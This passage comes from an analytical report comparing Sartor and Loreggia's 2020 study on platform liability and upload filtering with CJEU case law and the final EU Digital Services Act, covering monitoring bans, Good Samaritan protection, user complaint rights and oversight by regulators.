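In *SABAM v Netlog* (2012), SABAM, a Belgian organisation that manages music copyrights, wanted the social network Netlog to filter uploads for all the works SABAM managed. The CJEU ruled against such an order because it would not strike a fair balance between copyright and both Netlog's freedom to conduct a business and its users' rights to data protection and information.

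In *Glawischnig-Piesczek* (2019), an Austrian politician wanted Facebook to remove a defamatory post and others like it. The CJEU held that a court may order a platform to block equivalent posts if the message remains essentially unchanged and contains elements that the order specifies. The differences in wording must also be so small that the platform needs no "independent assessment" and can use automated tools. The CJEU reasoned that this balanced protecting the politician's reputation against sparing Facebook an excessive burden.

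*Glawischnig-Piesczek* supports the authors' reading better than *Netlog* does. In *Netlog*, the CJEU first found that the order would require general monitoring, because the company would have to watch almost all its users' data. It considered the balance of rights afterwards, as a further objection. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, the court did balance interests, but it also gave a criterion that doesn't depend on balancing, which is whether the platform must judge the content for itself. That criterion has a weakness, because software can find a repeated insult without any independent assessment but may then also block a news report that quotes the insult.

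The study also cites the wrong case, *Promusicae* (2008), for the view that filtering a whole communications network for copyrighted works goes beyond reasonable care. *Promusicae* was about whether a telephone company had to reveal the identities of customers suspected of sharing files. The ruling on network filtering is *Scarlet Extended* (2011), in which the CJEU rejected an order that an internet provider filter all its customers' traffic. The study's footnotes give both cases the same official identifier, which belongs to *Scarlet Extended*. The argument still holds, but *Scarlet Extended* is the correct case to cite for it.

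### What later judgments changed

In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the CJEU applied the copyright rules that preceded Article 17 and largely agreed with the study on reasonable care. As the court later summarised the ruling, a platform doesn't itself communicate a work to the public merely because users can upload infringing copies. It does so if, for example, it knows or ought to know of infringement in general and fails to take the technological measures expected of "a reasonably diligent operator". But it loses the hosting exemption only if it knows of specific illegal acts, rather than infringement in general, or plays an active role that gives it knowledge of or control over the content. The court also said that using software to detect infringing videos doesn't amount to such a role. That removed much of the penalty for moderating that had worried Sartor and Loreggia, at least for copyright.

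In *Poland*, the CJEU upheld Article 17 although it limits expression, because the court found its safeguards for users sufficient. Poland had argued that a wrongly blocked post might lose its interest before anyone restored it. The CJEU treated complaint procedures as additional to the ban on blocking lawful content, so a platform can't rely on appeals to excuse a poor filter. According to TorrentFreak's *'Upload Filters' Don't Violate Freedom of Expression, EU Top Court Rules*, filters are acceptable as long as they can sufficiently distinguish legal from illegal content. The court's approach is stricter than the study's, which relies more on remedies to correct mistakes.

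The CJEU also carried over the criterion from *Glawischnig-Piesczek* that the law can't require a platform to block an upload if the platform would need an independent assessment to find it unlawful. This makes it harder, after 2022, to maintain that "general" has no meaning apart from balancing. But the CJEU was reviewing a directive and didn't test any actual filter. It left national lawmakers and courts to decide whether any existing software can tell a parody from a copy well enough.

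*Russmedia* (2025) fits the study's analysis least well. An advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photos and telephone number. Russmedia, which ran the site, removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it, according to SCL's *ECJ rules online marketplaces are responsible for personal data in user ads*. A first court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court reversed the award on the ground that Russmedia was only a host.

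The CJEU (2025) held that the marketplace was itself responsible for the personal data in the advertisement under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Before publication, a marketplace must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as information about a person's sex life, and check whether the advertiser is that person. If the advertiser is someone else, the marketplace must refuse the advertisement unless the person concerned has explicitly consented or another exception applies. Conventus Law explains that neither the hosting exemption nor the ban on general monitoring releases a marketplace from these duties.

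The CJEU treated data protection as a reason against filtering in *Netlog*, but as a reason to check content before it is published in *Russmedia*. The *Russmedia* duty is near the broad end of the study's scale because it covers a whole category of content, and it requires an assessment that software can't easily make. The court didn't ask whether the category was too general for Article 15, because it treated data protection as a separate body of law. Sartor and Loreggia did not anticipate that a duty to screen could bypass Article 15 in this way.

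Commentators disagree about how large a change this is. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU's Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* finds no fundamentally new principles in the judgment, but expects major consequences for marketplaces and other platforms that host users' content. Mondaq's *Toward a two tier liability regime for online platforms* suggests it may be another step away from the ban on general monitoring. The judgment's impact depends heavily on whether courts extend it to social networks. Health, religion and political opinions also count as sensitive data, so an ordinary post about a friend's illness could then require a check before publication. Removal within an hour had not helped the woman in *Russmedia*, which explains why the CJEU wanted prevention, but it doesn't show that the same duty would be proportionate for billions of everyday posts.

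A temporary regulation lets providers voluntarily scan unencrypted messages for child sexual abuse material until 3 April 2028, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that negotiators had not agreed on permanent rules by 2 December 2026, and that Parliament still insisted that detection be targeted and approved by a judge, which the Council and the Commission opposed.

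## What did the authors recommend, and how much of it became law?

Sartor and Loreggia ended their study with seven proposals for the planned DSA. The EU adopted that law on 19 October 2022, according to Parliament's summary of the final act. The table compares the proposals with the final text published by the Council of the EU (2022). "Adopted" means that the DSA contains a similar rule, whether or not the rule came from the study.

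| Proposal | Final DSA | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Protect platforms from liability only if they take reasonable measures against unlawful content | Articles 4 to 6 keep the older exemptions; a host loses its protection if it knows of illegal content and fails to act | Rejected |
| Add a Good Samaritan clause | Article 7 protects diligent, good-faith action against illegal content | Adopted in part |
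| Allow broader monitoring duties under four conditions | Article 8 keeps the ban on general monitoring and has no such exception | Rejected |
| Give users notice, an explanation and human review | Articles 14 to 17, 20 and 21 require reasons, complaint systems and access to outside dispute bodies | Adopted and extended |
| Set up authorities modelled on data protection | Articles 49 and 61 provide for national coordinators and a European Board | Adopted in part |
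| Lighten the burden on small firms and support affordable filters | Articles 15 and 19 exempt micro and small firms from several duties | Adopted in part |
| Take an EU-wide approach | The DSA applies directly in every member state | Adopted |

### Liability and reasonable measures

Under the hosting exemption, a platform that never looks for illegal posts can stay protected because it doesn't know about them. Sartor and Loreggia wanted to remove this advantage. Their model was a proposal by Danielle Citron, an American law professor, and Benjamin Wittes, a legal commentator, to amend section 230. Under that proposal, a provider would lose its immunity if it failed to take "reasonable steps to address unlawful uses of its service that clearly create serious harm" and harm resulted.

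A court would decide whether a measure was reasonable by weighing how much serious harm it would prevent, how much lawful content it would block, what it would cost, how it would affect people's use of the platform, and the platform's size and business model. Sartor and Loreggia limited the duty to a necessary minimum. A platform could filter hate speech, for example, but would not lose its protection merely for choosing not to. They expected some cases to be easy, such as a site devoted to revenge porn, and hoped for guidance on others from specific rules, judgments and decisions by authorities.

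If a forum hosts a defamatory post that nobody has reported, the victim could argue under the study's rule that the forum should have taken some precaution, and the court would have to weigh all five considerations. Under Article 6 of the DSA, the forum is normally protected until it learns of the post and fails to act. The DSA's rule is easier to apply but gives the forum less reason to look for illegal posts. Under the study's rule, a forum that can't predict what a court will call reasonable may filter too much, just to be safe, and limiting the duty to a minimum helps only once someone has specified that minimum.

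The DSA does address some of Sartor and Loreggia's other concerns about liability. Under its preamble, a platform doesn't acquire specific knowledge of illegal content merely by indexing posts, offering a search function or recommending content. Sartor and Loreggia also thought platforms deserve protection when they help users find relevant material. A provider that deliberately works with users on illegal activities loses the exemption from liability, as the revenge porn site would. However, the DSA keeps the three categories of transmission, caching and hosting, which they considered outdated. The preamble explains how newer services, such as cloud infrastructure and virtual private networks, can fit into these categories.

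### Protection for platforms that moderate

The Good Samaritan clause was meant to let platforms remove unlawful or objectionable material in good faith without becoming liable for it or losing their other protections. Article 7 of the DSA is narrower. A provider doesn't lose the liability exemptions solely because it voluntarily looks for and removes illegal content, as long as it acts diligently and in good faith. According to the preamble, this includes treating users without discrimination, protecting them against unjustified removals, and using automated tools reliable enough to keep errors as low as possible.

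Platforms that search for illegal content still take on some legal risk. If a filter flags a threat and a moderator recognises it as illegal, the platform now knows about it and loses its exemption unless it acts quickly. Article 7 also doesn't protect a platform from a claim by a user whose lawful post it wrongly removed. The study's wording follows the American model and could be read as offering that protection, although the authors also wanted users to be able to challenge removals.

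Sartor and Loreggia wanted the clause to cover lawful but objectionable posts, whereas Article 7 mentions only illegal content and compliance with the law. The preamble narrows the difference by including good-faith measures to meet the DSA's requirements on how platforms apply their own terms. Those requirements, in Article 14, also limit arbitrary removals, because a platform must apply its restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' freedom of expression and other fundamental rights. The study had suggested that consumer law might already make a contract term allowing unlimited removals unfair, but the DSA gives users a more direct argument against arbitrary ones.

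### When could the law require a filter?

Sartor and Loreggia thought that, given the technology available in 2020, the law could require upload filters only for copies of uniquely identified items and for variants that software could recognise as modifications of them. They considered categories such as "terrorist propaganda" or "violations of IP" (intellectual property) too abstract for a compulsory filter, though platforms could still filter for them voluntarily.

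Their proposed exception to the monitoring ban would have allowed this answer to change. A duty would count as specific if it concerned individually identified items, for example files at given web addresses. Any broader duty would remain prohibited unless it met all of these conditions:

- it covers a set of unlawful items described in clear, unambiguous language;
- automated tools can detect those items accurately and cost-effectively;
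- the platforms concerned have access to such tools, given their resources and business models;
- using the tools on those items strikes an acceptable balance between the interests at stake.

A duty for large platforms to block copies of known child abuse images would probably meet the conditions. A duty to block all hate speech would be hard to justify under the first two, because people disagree about what counts as hate speech and filters make many mistakes. A duty to recognise any film in a large database might meet the conditions for YouTube but fail the third for a small forum.

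These conditions would give courts more concrete criteria than the word "general". But the second condition doesn't specify how accurate a tool must be, and the fourth brings back the balancing of interests that had made the case law hard to predict. The ban would also cover less as filters improved. A government could call the best model in the Bluesky test accurate and cost-effective, and a civil liberties group could reasonably disagree because nearly half of the model's flags were wrong.

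Article 8 of the DSA keeps the ban on general monitoring duties without the proposed exception, which avoids this argument. The preamble adds that providers should not face such a duty "de facto" either, which could matter for laws that set short removal deadlines.

In practice, the study and the law differ less than they appear to. The DSA leaves copyright law and the special rules on video platforms and terrorist content in force. A video platform therefore still has to match uploads against works that copyright holders have identified, which is similar to the only type of compulsory filter that Sartor and Loreggia accepted. Courts and authorities can also order a platform to prevent a particular infringement, as long as the order respects the monitoring ban.

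### Reasons, complaints and human review

The proposal on users' remedies came closest to the final law. Sartor and Loreggia started from Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people rights when software uses their personal data to make important decisions about them. These include the rights to have a human intervene, to express their view and to contest the decision. They wanted similar rights for people whose posts a filter removes or demotes, and for people who say that a post harms them. They thought the explanation of a decision could simply name the type of abuse, such as nudity or the infringement of a particular work.

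The DSA requires considerably more. Suppose a platform's software removes a photograph of a statue for nudity. The platform's terms must already describe its moderation tools, and the platform must give the user a statement of reasons by the time the removal takes effect. The statement must set out the facts, the rule the platform applied, any use of automation and how to contest the decision. The user then has at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform may not decide the complaint by automation alone, and suitably qualified staff must supervise the decision.

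If the platform still refuses to restore the photograph, the user can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national authority. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. It may charge the user no more than a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform must pay the body's fees and reimburse the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses doesn't have to pay the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith. The body's decision isn't binding, so the platform can still refuse to restore the photograph, but the user can go to court at any stage.

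Someone who reports illegal content has comparable rights. The platform must tell them what it decided, and they can complain if the post stays online. This largely meets the authors' demand that both sides be able to challenge a decision. The DSA also addresses their concern about spam and fake complaints. After a warning, platforms must suspend the handling of complaints from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones. Platforms also need not send a statement of reasons when they restrict deceptive mass advertising.

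The DSA's guarantee of human review is weaker than the one the study recommended. Sartor and Loreggia wanted users to be able to obtain a "fresh human assessment", but a platform could arguably comply with the DSA by having employees supervise software that recommends the outcome. Article 20 requires platforms to handle complaints in a timely manner, but it sets no deadline in days and doesn't require them to restore the post in the meantime.

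The European Commission's figures on internal complaints are the clearest evidence that users benefit. Since the DSA began to apply, platforms have reversed about 50 million decisions, or 30% of those contested through internal complaints. But the total combines different platforms and types of decision and, like YouTube's appeal figures, leaves out mistakes that nobody contested.

The DSA also requires platforms to send their decisions and statements of reasons to a public database, the DSA Transparency Database. Researchers can use it to compare the grounds that platforms give and how often they report using automation. It is less useful for finding mistakes, because platforms describe their own decisions and the required statement doesn't have to reproduce the post. If a platform reports removing an image for nudity, for example, a reader can't tell from that whether the image showed a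 person or a statue.

For disputes taken to outside bodies, platforms must report the number of cases, their outcomes, the median time to resolve them and the share of decisions the platform carried out. The last figure is particularly important because the decisions aren't binding, so platforms could ignore those in users' favour. Even a high compliance rate would cover only users who knew about the procedure and were willing to use it.

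### Authorities, small firms and EU-wide rules

Sartor and Loreggia thought no fixed set of rules could settle every moderation dispute. They wanted public authorities to develop guidance through experience, as data protection authorities do under the GDPR. The Commission could issue detailed regulations, while national media or telecommunications authorities could order platforms to remove or restore content and specify which preventive measures were reasonable. Platforms could challenge these decisions in court. Sartor and Loreggia suggested that existing European bodies or a new one coordinate between countries, possibly following the example of the European Central Bank's role in supervising banks.

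The DSA created a similar structure with different powers. Each member state appoints an independent Digital Services Coordinator, which can investigate platforms, order them to stop breaking the DSA and fine them, or ask a court to do so. The coordinators work with the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which Article 61 establishes. The Commission alone enforces the special duties of the largest platforms, an arrangement somewhat like the banking model.

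But the coordinators supervise whether platforms comply with the DSA, which gives them no general power to decide which posts stay online. The DSA sets conditions for orders to remove illegal content, but an authority's power to issue them has to come from other EU or national law. This keeps most decisions about individual posts away from the new regulators. The disadvantage is that users may have to wait for a dispute body or court to decide the case, whereas the study would have let a regulator order the post restored.

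Sartor and Loreggia recommended adjusting the required measures to a firm's size and resources and to the harm its users might suffer. The DSA relies mainly on size. Firms with fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million are generally exempt from transparency reports and from the rules on internal complaints and out-of-court dispute settlement. They must still accept reports of illegal content and give reasons for removals. A size limit is easy to apply, but it can exempt a small site that hosts very harmful material, and it gives users of exempt sites fewer ways to challenge a mistake. Sartor and Loreggia also wanted public support for open-source filters and data sets, which the DSA doesn't provide.

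The DSA follows their EU-wide approach more closely. It is a regulation, so it applies without national implementing laws, and platforms face the same basic duties across the EU. National law can still determine whether a particular post is illegal, for example as defamation. Sartor and Loreggia wanted this division because countries disagree about which speech is unlawful but can still agree on what they may demand of platforms.

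### New duties for the largest platforms

The DSA's most important addition to the study's recommendations is a set of duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess, at least once a year, the "systemic risks" their services create, including the spread of illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, and harm to elections, public health or children. The assessment must consider how moderation and recommendation systems affect these risks, so a company has to examine the lawful speech it suppresses as well as the illegal posts it misses.

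Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. A platform might change its recommendation system, process reports faster or improve its moderation. Independent auditors check compliance every year at the platform's expense. The Article 35 requirement brings back something like the study's reasonable measures, but a platform that fails to take them risks a fine and does not automatically become liable for its users' posts. Article 54 also lets users seek compensation for damage caused by a breach of the DSA, although proving that a missing precaution caused a particular loss would often be difficult.

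These duties could still lead to more filtering. If a company finds that terrorist videos spread on its service within minutes, an upload filter may be the easiest measure to defend to an auditor. Article 8 prevents the Commission from demanding general monitoring but doesn't prevent a company from choosing it. The company must also consider the effect on freedom of expression, which gives auditors and regulators a reason to ask about false positives.

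### Did the study influence the law?

Similarities between the study and the DSA don't show that legislators used the study, and the timing makes a large influence on Parliament's first position unlikely. Parltrack, a website that follows Parliament's work, dates amendments in the Internal Market Committee to 18 May 2020 and amendments in JURI, the committee that had requested the study, to 5 June. The Civil Liberties Committee's amendments, in the European Parliament's *Digital Services Act and fundamental rights issues posed* (2020), are dated 24 June.

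Parliament published the study on 15 September. The Civil Liberties Committee voted a week later and opposed automated tools in moderation, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs oppose automated content moderation tools*. JURI and the Internal Market Committee voted on 28 September, according to Agence Europe's *Part of European Parliament lays foundations for future Digital Services Act*. JURI's members had less than two weeks with the published version, though they may have heard about the findings earlier.

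On 20 October, Parliament adopted three resolutions on the DSA. The one prepared by JURI passed by 637 votes to 26, with 28 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary of the vote. The Internal Market resolution passed by 571 to 26, with 94 abstentions, and the Civil Liberties resolution by 566 to 45, with 80 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *La législation sur les services numériques et les problèmes qui se posent* (2020). In *How the Parliament stakes out its DSA position* (2020), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, praised the resolutions' strong safeguards for fundamental rights but noted that the resolutions were not legally binding.

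In the JURI resolution, Parliament opposed upload filters much more firmly than Sartor and Loreggia had. It said the DSA must not require "any form of fully automated ex-ante controls of content" unless existing EU law did. It added that platforms' voluntary measures must not result in "upload-filtering of content" or other automated checks before publication. Taken literally, this would stop a platform from choosing to block known abuse images before publication. Sartor and Loreggia wanted the law to encourage voluntary filtering, and the DSA is closer to their study than to the resolution on this point.

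Parliament's resolution also differed from the study by calling for the DSA's moderation measures to cover only illegal content and for the courts to have the final say on whether a post was illegal. Its draft law would have kept a reported post visible while the platform assessed its legality, which would have reduced the damage from mistaken reports but left some harmful posts online for longer. Parliament agreed with the study on the need for human review, independent dispute settlement and European oversight. Its proposal for a public database of removal decisions resembles the DSA Transparency Database more closely than any of the study's recommendations do.

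The resolution lists an assessment by Parliament's research service of the value of a DSA as a source, but not Sartor and Loreggia's study. Several of their ideas had also appeared elsewhere. They cite 2020 work by Alexandre de Streel and Martin Husovec, who advised the Internal Market Committee, for personalised explanations, audits and an EU regulator that works closely with national authorities. They also took from it the idea of protecting platforms from liability if they comply with the outcome of dispute settlement, but Article 21 of the DSA doesn't include this protection. The GDPR and the Copyright Directive already contained rights to human review. Legislators could therefore have reached most of the adopted remedies without the study, though some may have used it in discussions without citing it.
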